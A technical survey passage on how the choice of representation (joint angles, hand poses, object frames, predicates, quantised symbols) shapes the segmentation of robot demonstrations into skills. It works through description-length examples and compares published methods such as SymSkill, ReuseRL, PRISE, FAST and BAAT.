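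A joint-angle dictionary with a tight tolerance could therefore split the second reach into as many as six skills, one for each starting position. Hand coordinates are the better choice here for someone who wants the subtask "move the object from the centre to the second target", but joint angles would be better if the demonstrator was deliberately steering the elbow around an obstacle.

It isn't always possible to choose between joint angles and hand poses. Tao and colleagues point out that demonstrations by people, rather than by a remotely controlled robot, contain no robot joint angles.

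### Near full reach

The conversion also breaks down in certain postures, called singularities. For the two-link arm, the volume factor from the change-of-variables formula is |sin θ₂|, which is 1 when the elbow is at 90 degrees, 0.87 at 120 degrees, and zero when the arm is straight. Close to that straight posture, tiny hand movements require large joint movements. Pulling the hand in by a hundredth of a link length from full reach bends the elbow by 11.5 degrees.

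The choice between joint angles and hand coordinates affects the number of pieces. Suppose the hand withdraws towards the shoulder at constant speed, from a distance of 2 to a distance of 1. In hand coordinates, this motion is one piece. In joint angles, at a tolerance of 0.15, it takes three pieces, and the first can cover no more than 9% of the distance. The extra boundaries come from the geometry of the arm rather than the task, and they could disappear if the demonstrator stood closer to the table.

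### Angles or changes of angle

A recording can contain the angles or positions, or only the changes from one reading to the next. Either version can be recovered from the other if the starting position is known, but their shortest segmentations may still differ. In the example, at 100 readings per second, no coordinate of the hand changes by more than 0.012 link lengths between readings, so with a tolerance of 0.15 link lengths on these changes, a single piece would cover the whole recording. The recording could instead contain velocities, with each piece described by a constant velocity and a tolerance of 0.15 link lengths per second. The stroke would again be one piece, but the arc would take six rather than two.

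Errors in increments also add up. In *Demystifying Action Space Design for Robotic Manipulation Policies*, Feng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) prove that summing k successive increments can enlarge the overall error by a factor of about (2k + 1)/π, which is 38.5 for 60 steps. Measuring every reading from the start of the 60 steps avoids this enlargement. In *When Do Discrete Actions Make Good Continuous Controllers?*, Yi, Dasgupta and colleagues (2026) use this method for hand poses and call it relative, as distinct from delta and absolute. A slow drift would likewise add little to the length of a code that assumes independent errors in the increments, but it would lengthen a code for positions.

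Position can be measured from where the whole demonstration began. *When Absolute State Fails* (2026) tests a version of this that sets the robot's position on its rails to zero at the start of each episode. This only shifts the origin, so the segment boundaries within a single recording stay the same. The labels can change, because two demonstrations that began at different points on the rails can now share a skill.

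Increments also remove fixed errors in a joint's zero point, which would otherwise prevent two robots' recordings from matching. In *Hidden Variables Behind Real-Robot Data Quality*, the Maniformer Real-World Manipulation Team (2026) added such errors to demonstrations of a test-tube handover. Robots trained only on shifted data succeeded in 26.7% of trials, compared with 66.7% when a quarter of the data had the correct zero points. The commands in that experiment were already increments, but the robot's joint readings were not.

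A wrong zero point matters more when someone converts the angles to hand positions. If the elbow sensor reads 10 degrees too high in the two-link example, the calculated path of the straight stroke sags by 0.064 in the middle, so at a tolerance of 0.05 the stroke needs a second piece.

### Which space robots learn from more easily

Feng and colleagues ran the largest of these comparisons, with over 13,000 trials on real robots and more than 500 trained models. They measured how well a policy (a program that turns camera images and other readings into movements) carried out tasks such as picking up a cup, but they did not measure segmentation. Their policies predict two seconds of movement at a time, whatever the subtask, so the results bear only indirectly on the choice of language.

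The table gives their overall average scores out of 100, which include partial credit on the real robots and success rates in simulation. The regression policy predicts one course of action directly, while the flow-matching policy gradually turns random noise into an action and can represent several good alternatives.

| Policy | Hand, absolute | Hand, incremental | Joint, absolute | Joint, incremental |
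|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression | 63.4 | 78.4 | 71.2 | 79.7 |
| Flow matching | 71.9 | 82.9 | 79.6 | 88.0 |

The incremental versions, measured from the start of each two-second stretch, outperform the absolute ones in every pairing. Joint space also outperforms hand poses, but for regression with increments the difference is only 1.3 points, smaller than the standard error of the joint-space score.

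The lead also depends on the setting. With 100 demonstrations per task, regression with increments scored 75.6 in hand space and 69.7 in joint space, but with 500 it scored 90.0 and 91.3. With flow matching, joint space scored higher even with 100 demonstrations, at 77.2 to 70.1. Hand space did better when Feng and colleagues trained one policy for two different robots or adapted a model already trained on other robots. They attribute this to hand poses depending less on how a particular arm is built.

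Other experiments partly contradict these results. Azimi, Farrahi and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning for Vision-based Robotic Manipulation*, trained policies by trial and error in simulation, where policies in all four action spaces picked up a block at least 98% of the time. On the real arm, both joint-space versions succeeded in all 12 trials, hand-pose increments in five, and hand velocities in none. They suspect the failures came from converting hand targets to joint commands, which can demand abrupt movements near singularities. The Astribot Team (2025), in *Towards Human-level Intelligence via Human-like Whole-Body Manipulation*, nevertheless chose hand-space increments for a robot with many more joints, arguing that errors accumulate more when a policy learns in joint space. *MolmoB0T* (2026) reports that absolute joint commands clearly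 beat incremental ones on a real arm, though the two did about equally well in simulation.

Much of the difference between the spaces in these studies comes from executing the movement, which a segmenter doesn't do. A hand-space policy may fail near full reach because the arm can't follow its commands, even if hand poses divide the demonstration where the demonstrator would. The advantage of hand space across different robots is more relevant, because a skill dictionary also has to recognise the same movement when another arm makes it. But in the two-link example, a dictionary of hand movements would still cut the arc at the top, even though it would work equally well on an arm of different proportions.

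## Object states and reference frames

Joint angles and hand poses describe the robot but not the objects it handles. A recording can instead give the hand's position relative to an object, such as a cup, or track only the objects. Measuring the hand's position relative to an object mostly changes which segments count as the same skill. Tracking only the objects changes where the boundaries between segments fall, because a boundary can then appear only when an object starts moving, stops or changes how it moves.

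### One reach to five cups

Suppose a demonstrator reaches for a cup five times, with the cup in a different place each time. Relative to the cup, the hand always follows the same curved path, which takes 60 bits to store. The table is 128 cm square, so a position to the nearest centimetre takes 14 bits.

In table coordinates, the five paths are five different curves. Storing them takes 300 bits, and specifying which one each demonstration uses takes another 12. A reference frame is an origin and a set of axes to measure from. In a frame centred on the cup, all five paths are the same curve, so the dictionary stores it only once. Specifying one of four frames (the cup's, the shelf's, the table's or the robot's) takes 2 bits per reach, which brings the total to 70 bits. The cup's position takes 14 bits per demonstration in either case.

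A code in table coordinates could also store one path and shift it, at 14 bits per reach, for a total of 130 bits. The code in the cup's frame is shorter because the receiver already knows where the cup is, and so how far to shift the path. With only one demonstration, though, the cup's frame takes 62 bits and the table's takes 60, so description length gives no reason to prefer the cup's frame.

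While the cup stands still, switching to its frame only shifts and rotates the hand's path, so the boundaries within a reach don't move. They can move once the hand picks up the cup. If the hand lifts the cup, carries it sideways and lowers it onto the shelf, the hand's path in table coordinates has three straight pieces. In the cup's frame the hand isn't moving, so the whole movement is one piece, and the recording no longer shows where the cup went.

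*DemoHLM* (Fu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) generates training data for a humanoid robot from a single demonstration by replaying hand poses relative to an object. When the robot lifts a cube, its hands may hardly move relative to the cube, so hand poses in the object's frame alone contain little information about the lift. The method therefore switches frames at first contact and records later hand poses relative to the hand's pose at that moment.

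*RE4* (Chawla and Shome, 2026) offers some evidence that object frames make demonstrations reusable. The system finds the recorded demonstration closest to the current situation, adapts it to the object's current pose, plans a path to its starting point and replays it. When the simulator supplied object poses, the system succeeded in 95% of trials on a task with a can, compared with 29% for a version that replayed the demonstration as recorded. That version also lacked the planned path to the starting point, so the object frame may not account for the whole difference.

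### Cutting where objects start and stop

If only the cup's pose is recorded, the cup task has three segments, in which the cup rests on the table, moves, and rests on the shelf. Reaching becomes part of the first segment and withdrawing becomes part of the last, because many different scenes share the same cup pose.

*SymSkill* (Shao, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) keeps the gripper in the recording but takes its boundaries from the objects. It starts from the tracked position and orientation of the gripper and every relevant object, computes how fast each one moves and turns, and marks a change point where either speed crosses a fixed threshold. Like the other segmenters discussed below, it doesn't minimise description length.

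A motion segment runs from when an object starts moving until it stops. The premotion segment is the period before it, when only the gripper moves. This division assumes that at most one object moves with the gripper at a time. In the cup task, reaching for the cup and closing the gripper would form one segment, and carrying the cup would form another. If the demonstrator went on to move something else, withdrawing from the shelf would begin the next reach.

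The system then chooses a frame for each segment. For a premotion segment, it uses the object that is about to move. For a motion segment, it uses a reference object, such as the sink that a cup is going into or the cabinet that a door turns against. To identify this object, the system prompts Gemini 2.5 Pro, a model that handles both images and text, with several images from the segment and the question of which object in the scene the held object is moving towards.

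Finally, SymSkill builds predicates from the relative poses. Shao, Zheng and colleagues describe these predicates as clusters of end poses, but they use poses from the whole motion segment because the last frame alone is unreliable when there are few demonstrations or when the gripper pushes an object without grasping it. They fit one normal distribution to the gripper's positions relative to the object and another to its relative orientations. The predicate is true when a new pose is close enough to the centres of both distributions, relative to their spread. For predicates about two objects, such as a lid being on a pan, they fit the moved object's pose relative to the reference object and include about two seconds of data after the moved object stops.

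With 5 to 10 demonstrations per task, SymSkill completed 12 simulated kitchen tasks in 85% of trials on average. Shao, Zheng and colleagues report that it segmented the demonstrations correctly, but the success rate is a poor measure of segmentation because it also depends on how the system generates movements. When they replaced only the part that generates movements, success fell to 3.3%. After five minutes of play with a real gripper, one learned skill for picking something up from a red plate required another object to be on a white plate, only because that had happened to be true every time.

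Minimising description length would replace the speed threshold with a comparison of bits. Suppose a bump rocks the cup by 1 cm for five readings, and the code assumes errors with a standard deviation of 1 cm. Treating the cup as stationary throughout takes 3.6 extra bits, while cutting out the bump takes about 20 bits for the two boundaries alone. The shortest description therefore ignores the bump, whereas a speed threshold could create a segment there if the cup rocks fast enough. However, a code with straight pieces would split the carrying motion wherever the cup's path bends. To reproduce SymSkill's division, the code would have to allow any path between two resting places as a single piece.

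### Cutting where the relevant objects change

*Object Manipulation Learning by Imitation* (Zeng and Kuipers, 2016) uses an earlier rule that is closer to a code length. It cuts a demonstration where the reference object or the set of objects moving with the hand changes. The method searches for the most probable sequence of segments, so its scores convert directly into bits.

Suppose there are two blocks. Either can be the reference object, and the hand may be moving neither block, either one, or both. That gives eight combinations, or 3 bits per segment if all are equally likely. If segments last 100 steps on average, starting a new one takes another 6.6 bits. A cut therefore has to improve the fit by about 10 bits to shorten the total description. In effect, each segment gets its own description language, and the languages differ in their reference frame.

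The fit has two parts. One penalises a segment that lasts n steps and ends with the hand at a distance d from the reference object by 1.44nd bits. For 100 steps and a distance of 5 cm, that is 7.2 bits if the recording is in metres but 720 bits if it is in centimetres, so the unit matters here as it did with degrees and radians. The other rewards including objects that move with the hand. An object that follows the hand exactly multiplies the score by e^(n/2), which is equivalent to −0.72 bits per step. No code can assign a negative length, so the total isn't a true description length. A proper code could produce a similar preference by describing the path of the hand and the block once instead of twice when they move together.

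Zeng and Kuipers tested the rule on one recording of a person stacking a blue block on a green one. It produced three pieces:

| Piece | Moving | Reference object |
|---|---|---|
| Reach | Hand | Blue block |
| Stack | Hand and blue block | Green block |
| Withdraw | Hand | Blue block |

A method by Konidaris and colleagues, which splits a recording where a single estimate of future reward stops fitting, produced four pieces from the same recording. The extra boundary separated carrying the block from a period when the hand was almost still. Zeng and Kuipers count this as an error because the demonstrator was only moving slowly. Their own rule would also miss a deliberate pause, since neither the reference object nor the moving objects would change.

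### Choosing frames from end points

The reference frame can also be chosen after the segmentation. *Learning and Generalization of Complex Tasks from Unstructured Demonstrations* (Niekum, Osentoski and colleagues, 2012) first divides hand movements into skills with a statistical model. Each skill is a linear rule for predicting the next reading from the last one, and the model estimates the number of skills from the data.

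They then plotted the last point of every segment in a frame centred on each known object and in one centred on the robot's torso. They assigned segments to a frame if their end points formed a close cluster in it. If an end point belonged to clusters in more than one frame, they chose the frame with the largest cluster. They discarded clusters with only one member.

Description length gives a similar rule. Suppose end points can lie anywhere on a table 100 cm square, so specifying each one to the nearest centimetre takes 13.3 bits. If they fall within a 4 cm square in some object's frame, each takes 4 bits, plus 2 bits to name the frame. Specifying the square's position takes another 13.3 bits, but this is needed only once.

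| Segments ending in the square | Bits in table coordinates | Bits in the object's frame |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.3 | 19.3 |
| 2 | 26.6 | 25.3 |
| 3 | 39.9 | 31.3 |

With these code lengths, using the object's frame shortens the total description once there is a second segment. With a larger square or a longer list of frames, it would take more segments to shorten the description.

In Niekum and colleagues' method, the choice of reference frame changes the labels of segments but not their boundaries. They recorded seven demonstrations in which a robot picked up a marker from a whiteboard and, in most cases, then drew an X in a box. The statistical model gave reaching for the marker and drawing the X the same label because the two movements developed similarly from one reading to the next. Clustering the end points separated them, since one movement ended near the marker and the other near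 the box. After training, the robot performed the task in three new arrangements.

### Segmenting with and without video

Surgical recordings provide a more direct test of what happens when the features change. Transition state clustering looks for moments when movement switches from one linear rule to another, and groups those that recur at similar places and times across demonstrations. In *Transition State Clustering*, Krishnan, Garg and colleagues applied it to 67 recordings of needle passing and suturing. Besides the instruments' movements, they gave the method hand-made annotations of when the instrument grasped the needle and when the needle entered the tissue. The method found 83% of the transitions that experts had marked in needle passing and 73% in suturing. Both results were obtained with the annotations, so they don't show how much the annotations helped.

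Murali and colleagues later replaced the annotations with features that a pretrained network extracted from video. *Gesture Recognition in Robotic Surgery* (2021) reports that adding these features to the movement data improved segmentation. In *Unsupervised Trajectory Segmentation and Promoting of Multi-Modal Surgical Demonstrations* (2018), Shao, Zhao and colleagues compared several kinds of features on the same recordings. They used 11 demonstrations each of needle passing and suturing, by five experts, three intermediates and three novices. The movement data had 38 variables, including positions, speeds and gripper angles.

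The table shows how well the segments agreed with human labels. A score of 0 means the segments carry no information about the labels, and 100 means they match perfectly. SIFT is a hand-designed description of small image patches. The autoencoder is a network trained to compress and reconstruct frames of these surgical videos.

| Segmenter and features | Needle passing, experts | Needle passing, all 11 | Suturing, experts | Suturing, all 11 |
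|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transition state clustering, movement only | 21.6 | 17.0 | 43.2 | 25.7 |
| The same, plus SIFT | 31.0 | 28.2 | 48.0 | 37.7 |
| The same, plus pretrained network | 62.9 | 69.3 | 58.6 | 66.5 |
| The same, plus autoencoder | 72.6 | 71.2 | 65.5 | 67.2 |
| Gaussian mixture, movement only | 53.3 | 45.8 | 45.2 | 41.0 |
| Gaussian mixture, plus autoencoder | 59.3 | 58.7 | 57.5 | 51.4 |

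Video improved the score in every comparison, but the size of the gain depended on the segmenter. For expert needle passing, the autoencoder's features added 51 points to the score of transition state clustering but only 6 to that of a Gaussian mixture, a simpler method that groups similar readings.

Video also reduced the effect of the surgeon's skill. With movement data alone, transition state clustering scored 43.2 on suturing by experts and 25.7 when the less experienced surgeons were included. With the autoencoder, the scores were 65.5 and 67.2. *Task segmentation based on transition state clustering for surgical robot assistance* (2024) similarly describes visual features as compensating for variation in movement. A plausible reason is that a novice's hand may take a less direct path to the needle, but the needle still has to enter the tissue.

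The experiment has two weaknesses as a test of object states. Video shows the instruments as well as the needle and tissue, and Shao, Zhao and colleagues did not test video without movement data. The people who made the labels probably also watched the videos, which would favour video features.

If the code treats the errors in different variables as independent, the bits saved on each variable add up. Suppose encoding a boundary takes 10 bits, and placing one at a certain moment saves 6 bits on the instrument's path and 8 on the needle's. The shortest description of both paths would include that boundary because it saves 14 bits in total, while the shortest description of either path alone would omit it.

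### What object poses leave out

Some subtasks leave the objects where they are. A demonstrator may lean in to inspect a cup, wait for it to cool, or gesture towards it. Niekum and colleagues point out that a segmenter relying on the hand and object moving together can't describe gestures, or any action whose relevant object doesn't move with the hand.

Waiting can also be mislabeled. Chawla and Shome distinguish "transit", in which the hand moves freely, from "transfer", in which it carries the object. They formally define a step as transfer if the hand's movement exceeds the object's by less than a small threshold. A motionless hand above a motionless cup therefore counts as carrying it, unless the threshold is zero. In their tasks with grasping, they avoid this problem by using the gripper command instead. In another task, a tool pushes a T-shaped block to a target without grasping it,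 so every step counts as transit. Cutting at changes of mode would leave the demonstration in one piece, however many separate pushes it contained.

Pressing involves forces that poses may not reveal. When Zeng and Kuipers had a robot learn the stacking movement from observed poses, it never succeeded, because the recording contained no information about gripping the block. After they added the gripper's force to the actions it could learn, it succeeded every time.

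Willibald and Lee (2025), in *Hierarchical Task Decomposition for Execution Monitoring and Error Recovery*, include contact force when they segment demonstrations. In one task, a robot must grasp and lock a box. It must first press against the box without pushing in a locking pin, then push the pin in while turning the gripper. Their method groups readings by the goal the movement seems to approach and by features such as force and distance. They report that it outperformed earlier segmenters on tasks that depend on force.

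### When the object-centred path isn't enough

Chawla and Shome explicitly state the assumption behind these methods, that converting demonstrations to object-centred form preserves the information about the task. In their version, a transit segment contains hand poses relative to the object. A transfer segment contains the grasp, which stays fixed, and the object's path through the room. This keeps the lift when a robot picks up a cube, whereas recording only the hand in the object's frame would lose it.

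Recording an object's path in room coordinates fails if the goal moves. Suppose the demonstrator stacks the blue block on the green one, and the green block is somewhere else the next time. The recorded path leads to where the green block used to be. Chawla and Shome study tasks with one manipulated object and a goal fixed in the room, and they list tasks with several objects as untested. Measuring the blue block's path relative to the green block, as SymSkill and the method of Zeng and Kuipers do, solves this particular problem.

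Avoidance is harder. Suppose the hand goes around a vase on its way to the cup. In the cup's frame, the detour looks like part of the reach. If the cup moves and the vase doesn't, a replay makes the detour in the wrong place. None of the rules above would choose the vase as the reference object, because the hand doesn't end near it, it never moves, and nothing is carried towards it. When Chawla and Shome put a pillar in the robot's way, performance dropped sharply unless they first removed the demonstrations that would have hit it. That filter used the pillar's location, which the object-centred paths did not contain.

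A code that can use the vase's frame could recover the detour from several demonstrations if the vase stood in different places and the path always bent at the same distance from it. One demonstration isn't enough to distinguish a detour around the vase from a curved way of reaching for the cup.

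## Symbols and predicates

A demonstration can also be a string of symbols, such as motor commands or the predicates that became true during the task. Each segment is then a sequence of symbols from the skill dictionary, so there are no curves to fit or tolerances to set. The choice of symbols still affects the decomposition, and can move a boundary from one side of a grasp to the other.

### One grasp, two alphabets

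A robot moves along a row of cells. In each of eight demonstrations, it walks to an item, grasps it, carries it two cells to the right and drops it. The item starts one or two cells to the left or right of the robot, with two demonstrations for each of the four positions. The robot drops it at a bin, a shelf, a tray or a sink, in two demonstrations each. The demonstrator has two subtasks in mind, fetching and delivering, so the intended boundary falls just after the grasp.

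The motor alphabet has four symbols: L and R for a step, G for the grasp and D for the drop. The demonstrations are LGRRD, RGRRD, LLGRRD and RRGRRD, and each appears twice.

The predicate alphabet has six symbols: near the item, holding the item, and one for the item's arrival at each of the four destinations. The log records a predicate's symbol each time that predicate becomes true, so a demonstration might be logged as "near, holding, in the bin".

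This section again uses the code of Xu and colleagues, here with phrases of at most four symbols, so stating a phrase's length takes 2 bits. The totals exclude the number of bits needed to store single symbols, which is the same for every dictionary in a given alphabet.

| Alphabet | Phrases added | Bits to store them | Names used | Bits per name | Total bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motor | None | 0 | 44 | 2 | 88.0 |
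| Motor | GRRD | 10 | 20 | 2.32 | 56.4 |
| Motor | LG, RG, RRD (intended) | 20 | 20 | 2.81 | 76.1 |
| Predicate | None | 0 | 24 | 2.58 | 62.0 |
| Predicate | Near-holding | 7.2 | 16 | 2.81 | 52.1 |
| Predicate | Four whole tasks | 39.0 | 8 | 3.32 | 65.6 |

In the motor alphabet, the shortest description uses the phrase GRRD and splits the task before the grasp. RRD follows the grasp in every demonstration, so extending RRD to GRRD adds only 2 bits of storage and saves a name each time the phrase is used. The symbol before the grasp is sometimes L and sometimes R, so joining the grasp to the approach would take two phrases.

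In the predicate alphabet, "near" always comes before "holding", while any of four symbols can follow it. Joining the grasp to the delivery would take four phrases and 81.8 bits in total. The shortest description therefore joins it to the approach and cuts after the grasp, as the demonstrator intended. (The 52.1 bits aren't comparable with the 56.4, because the predicate log omits the robot's path.)

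In the motor alphabet, the choice of decomposition depends on the limit of four symbols per phrase. If phrases could have five symbols and stating the length still took 2 bits, storing LGRRD and RGRRD would give a total of 55.0 bits. That total would be lower than the one for storing GRRD, and the resulting decomposition would have no boundary next to the grasp.

More demonstrations of the same kind wouldn't bring back the intended boundary, because each one takes an average of 5.8 bits to encode with GRRD in the dictionary and at least 6.3 bits with any dictionary that cuts after the grasp.

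Boundaries fall where the data vary, and the alphabet determines which variation appears in the string. The starting position and the destination both varied in these demonstrations, but the motor alphabet records only the variation in starting position, and the predicate alphabet records only the variation in destination.

Predicates don't inherently favour the intended boundary. If one symbol for "delivered" replaced the four destinations, all eight strings would be identical. The shortest description would then store the whole task as one phrase and take 22.8 bits, compared with 37.2 for near-holding. The boundary would also disappear with the original six symbols if the demonstrator used the bin every time.

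### Finding phrases by merging pairs

Comparing every possible dictionary soon becomes impractical, so researchers usually build one by byte pair encoding. Philip Gage published this method in 1994 to compress files, and language model developers now use it to build vocabularies of word fragments. It replaces every occurrence of the most frequent pair of neighbouring symbols with a new symbol, adds that symbol to the dictionary, and repeats. Xu and colleagues accept a new symbol only if it shortens the total description.

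On the motor strings above, the most frequent pair is RR, which occurs ten times. Adding it to the dictionary lowers the total from 88.0 bits to 84.9. Adding GRR then lowers it to 81.2, and adding GRRD lowers it to 74.5. The next candidate, LL, would raise the total, so the procedure stops. The procedure also cuts before the grasp, but its description is 18 bits longer than the best one because RR and GRR stay in the dictionary.

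Xu and colleagues compared merging with an exhaustive search on about 200 random strings, in groups of ten. When both methods had to keep all single symbols, merging came within 0.14% of the best total. This was probably an easy test, because the strings had only two to six symbols and random strings contain few long repeats.

When the exhaustive search was then allowed to drop single symbols that longer phrases made unnecessary, the description length fell by 3.3%, but only 66% of the longer phrases matched those found by merging. A minor change to the dictionary rules therefore replaced about a third of the skills, even though the two descriptions were almost equally short.

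### Compression as a training signal

Xu and colleagues developed their code for ReuseRL, a method for training language models to carry out tasks by issuing text commands. The model learns by trial and error, and ReuseRL rewards it for solving tasks with action sequences that also occur in other solutions.

Each round of training has two stages. The first stage collects the successful attempts, converts every command into a symbol and merges pairs to build a dictionary C. It uses the same code as the eight deliveries, with the same limit of four symbols per phrase, and averages the total over the attempts.

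The second stage keeps the dictionary C fixed and changes the model. The reward for a successful attempt s is its usual reward minus a penalty proportional to seg(s, C)/T, where seg(s, C) is the smallest number of phrases from C that cover the attempt and T is the maximum number of steps. If C contains only single symbols, the penalty depends only on the number of steps. If C also contains longer phrases, a long attempt covered by a few of them can have a smaller penalty than a short attempt that needs more phrases.

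The alphabets come from rules that Xu and colleagues wrote by hand for each of three environments:

- ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks, has five symbols: explore, take, transport, transform and deliver. Heating, cooling and cleaning all count as "transform", and "go to" counts as "explore" or "transport" depending on whether the agent is carrying something.
- TextWorld-Cooking has ten symbols, including separate ones for cutting and cooking.
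- Countdown, a puzzle about reaching a target number by arithmetic, has 26.

A Countdown symbol gives the operation and the rough size of each number relative to the target: small, near the target (within 10%) or large. Four operations and six unordered pairs of sizes give 24 symbols, and there are two more for undoing a step and starting again. With the numbers 80, 2, 28 and 1 and a target of 54, one solution is 80 − 28 = 52, 52 + 2 = 54 and 54 × 1 = 54. Its first symbol is "subtract, large and small". A puzzle with different numbers can produce the same string of symbols, so its solution can use the same phrases.

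The table shows the percentage of tasks solved after training. The ALFWorld columns count a scene as solved if most of seven attempts succeed.

| Training signal | ALFWorld, familiar scenes | ALFWorld, unfamiliar scenes | Cooking | Countdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success only | 84.3 | 79.9 | 75.0 | 68.5 |
| Success, with a penalty on steps | 96.4 | 91.8 | 64.0 | 77.0 |
| Success, with a penalty on phrases | 97.1 | 93.3 | 81.7 | 80.4 |

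The phrase penalty has the highest score in every column, but its lead over the step penalty in ALFWorld is only one scene out of 140 and two out of 134. Its lead is much larger in cooking, where the step penalty produced a model that often recooked ingredients. Burned food accounted for 74% of that model's failures, compared with 3% under the phrase penalty.

Xu and colleagues also tested whether the meaning of the symbols matters. They kept 26 symbols for Countdown but assigned each possible action to one of them at random. The assignment was fixed, so equal actions still got equal symbols. Success fell from 80.37% to 75.23%. Looking for reusable phrases in these random symbols still worked better than training without compression (68.46%), but worse than the step penalty, which only counts steps (77.02%).

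This is direct evidence that the benefit of compression depends on the alphabet, but the comparison is only between a carefully designed alphabet and a random one. Two sensible alphabets might differ less. Success rates also don't measure whether the phrases match what a person would call a subtask.

The dictionary also depends on which attempts go into it. ReuseRL normally adds a store of 256 earlier successes to the current ones. Removing the store lowered success on Countdown to 68.94%, erasing almost all of the gain, but in cooking it raised success on hard recipes from 9.0% to 18.5%. Xu and colleagues attribute this increase to the many easy recipes in the store, whose phrases had crowded out the mix of cutting and cooking that hard recipes need.

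### Turning movements into symbols

ReuseRL starts from text commands, which are easy to sort by verb. A robot arm's recording consists of numbers, so it first requires a quantiser, a rule that assigns each action or short run of actions to one of a finite set of symbols. The quantiser's precision affects which phrases are worth storing.

Suppose a demonstrator repeats a four-step movement eight times. A coarse quantiser with four symbols gives ABCD every time. Under the code above, the eight recordings take 64 bits as single symbols and 28.6 bits with ABCD as a phrase. A finer quantiser splits each symbol into two, and sensor noise randomly determines which of the two appears. The recordings now take 96 bits as single symbols. Any particular pair, such as A₁B₂, occurs only twice on average. Storing it takes 8 bits and saves about 6, so the repeated movement usually yields no phrase.

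*Subwords as Skills* (Yunis, Jung and colleagues, 2023) sorted the recorded actions of simulated robots into k clusters of similar actions, gave each cluster a symbol and then merged pairs of symbols. The default was two clusters for each number in an action, or 16 for a four-legged robot with eight joints. Much larger values of k led to shorter skills, because fewer long sequences repeated.

The clusters depend on distances between actions, so a variable with a larger numerical range has more influence on the symbols. The clustering also doesn't take the situation into account, so the same motor command always gets the same symbol, whether the robot is reaching for a cup or backing away from a wall.

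The symbols in PRISE do depend on the situation. This system, which Zheng, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *PRISE*, built for robot arms, works as follows:

1. A neural network summarises the recent camera images as a list of numbers, the state.
2. The quantiser combines the state with the current action and chooses the nearest of ten learned codes.
3. Training adjusts the network and the codes so that the state and the code together predict both the next state and the original action.
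4. Byte pair encoding merges frequent sequences of codes until the dictionary has 200 entries.

PRISE fixes its dictionary's size in advance, so unlike Xu and colleagues' method, it doesn't weigh the bits needed to store a phrase against the bits the phrase saves.

Zheng and colleagues compared 10 codes with 40 and found clearly shorter phrases with 40. They also tested how well a robot learned new tasks from five demonstrations each, and found that phrases had less of an advantage over single codes when there were 40 or 50 codes. A finer alphabet can hide repetition, as in the ABCD example.

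The training objective also affects how distinct the codes are. If the codes only have to help recover the action, the network can often infer the action from the state alone and ignore the code, so several codes end up standing for nearly the same action. When Zheng and colleagues removed the prediction of the next state, their measure of the difference between codes fell from 72.4 to 14.5. Interchangeable codes make phrases harder to find, because the same movement can appear as several different sequences of codes.

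### Phrases that aren't segments

Byte pair encoding doesn't always divide a demonstration in time. FAST, which Pertsch, Stachowicz and colleagues (2025) developed for robots controlled by language models, applies it to a different kind of string.

FAST takes one second of actions at a time and rescales each variable so that most values lie between −1 and 1. It then represents each variable over that second as a sum of cosine waves, with one coefficient for each frequency. The low frequencies describe the general shape of the movement, and the high frequencies describe sudden changes. A constant command needs only the first coefficient. FAST multiplies the coefficients by 10 and rounds them, which turns most of the small ones into zeros. Finally, it writes them as a single string, with the lowest frequency of every variable first, and merges frequent pairs to build a dictionary of 1,024 entries.

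FAST compresses the recordings well. A second of shirt folding with two arms, sampled 50 times a second, contains 700 numbers, which FAST encodes in 53 symbols on average. A second of table clearing with one arm contains 140 numbers, which it encodes in 28. Pertsch and colleagues note that FAST uses about 30 symbols per arm in each of their datasets, largely regardless of the sampling rate.

A phrase in FAST might combine the slow component of the shoulder's motion with the slow component of the elbow's, both covering the same second. Boundaries between phrases therefore don't divide the demonstration into stretches of movement, and no phrase can extend beyond its second. If the same grasp happens 0.3 seconds later within that second, its coefficients change and its phrases may change with them.

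The order of the coefficients also determines which ones are adjacent and can therefore merge. Listing all the frequencies of one joint before moving to the next would favour phrases about single joints. Pertsch and colleagues put the low frequencies first because robots moved more steadily when the model predicted the overall shape of a movement before its details.

### Which movements get the same symbol

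A quantiser can group movements by their results instead of their commands. *Effect-Driven Skill Abstractions for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Kilic, Drexel and colleagues, 2026) uses one network to compress a short run of actions into a symbol. A second network predicts from that symbol and the current state where the robot will be at the end of the run. Two ways of moving the legs can therefore share a symbol if they take the robot to the same place.

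The symbols then resemble the predicate "near the item", which covered all four approaches in the delivery example. They also depend on which results the network is asked to predict. Kilic and colleagues include only features they consider relevant to the task, and leave out variables such as joint angles and velocities because predicting the full state would fill the symbols with irrelevant detail. For a robot crossing a maze, most of the resulting symbols would stand for directions of travel. A task that depended on posture would need other features, so the same recording would give a different string of symbols.

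A quantiser can ignore differences in direction. In *What Does a Skill Vocabulary Cost?*, Li, Blank and colleagues (2026) built a library of 256 short movements from demonstrations. Before comparing two movements, they rotated each about the vertical axis so that their overall horizontal displacements pointed the same way. A push to the left and a push forwards can then be the same skill. They didn't allow rotations about other axes, because a vertical lift would then match a horizontal push even though gravity makes them different tasks.

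Ignoring direction in the delivery example would replace L and R with a single symbol, S, for a step. The demonstrations would become SGSSD and SSGSSD, and two dictionaries would tie for the shortest description, at 48.3 bits. One contains GSSD, which places the cut before the grasp, and the other contains SGSS, which places it before the drop. The intended phrases, SG and SSD, would take 58.4 bits. Merging the two directions makes the intended division less of an outlier, but it still doesn't give the shortest description.

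### Accurate symbols and useful symbols

It can be misleading to judge a quantiser by how accurately its symbols reproduce the original movement, as designers often do. Dong, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior-Aligned Action Tokenization for Robot Policy Learning*, measured both accuracy and usefulness on 40 simulated tasks from the LIBERO benchmark. For accuracy, they converted the demonstrations into symbols and back into movements, then checked whether these still completed the task. For usefulness, they trained a policy to choose symbols based on camera images and measured its success.

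| Quantiser | Reconstructed demonstrations that succeed (%) | Policy success (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Binning, one symbol per number | 93.0 | 45.2 |
| FAST | 90.3 | 63.5 |
| OAT, rough shape first | 58.5 | 76.5 |
| BAAT, similar movements aligned | 71.5 | 79.0 |

The two quantisers that reproduce demonstrations most accurately have the least successful policies. BAAT, Dong and colleagues' method, aligns movements that follow a similar course at different speeds and gives them similar symbols. Without this alignment, 80.5% of the reconstructed demonstrations succeeded and the policy solved 70.2% of tasks. With it, fewer reconstructions succeeded but the policy solved more tasks.

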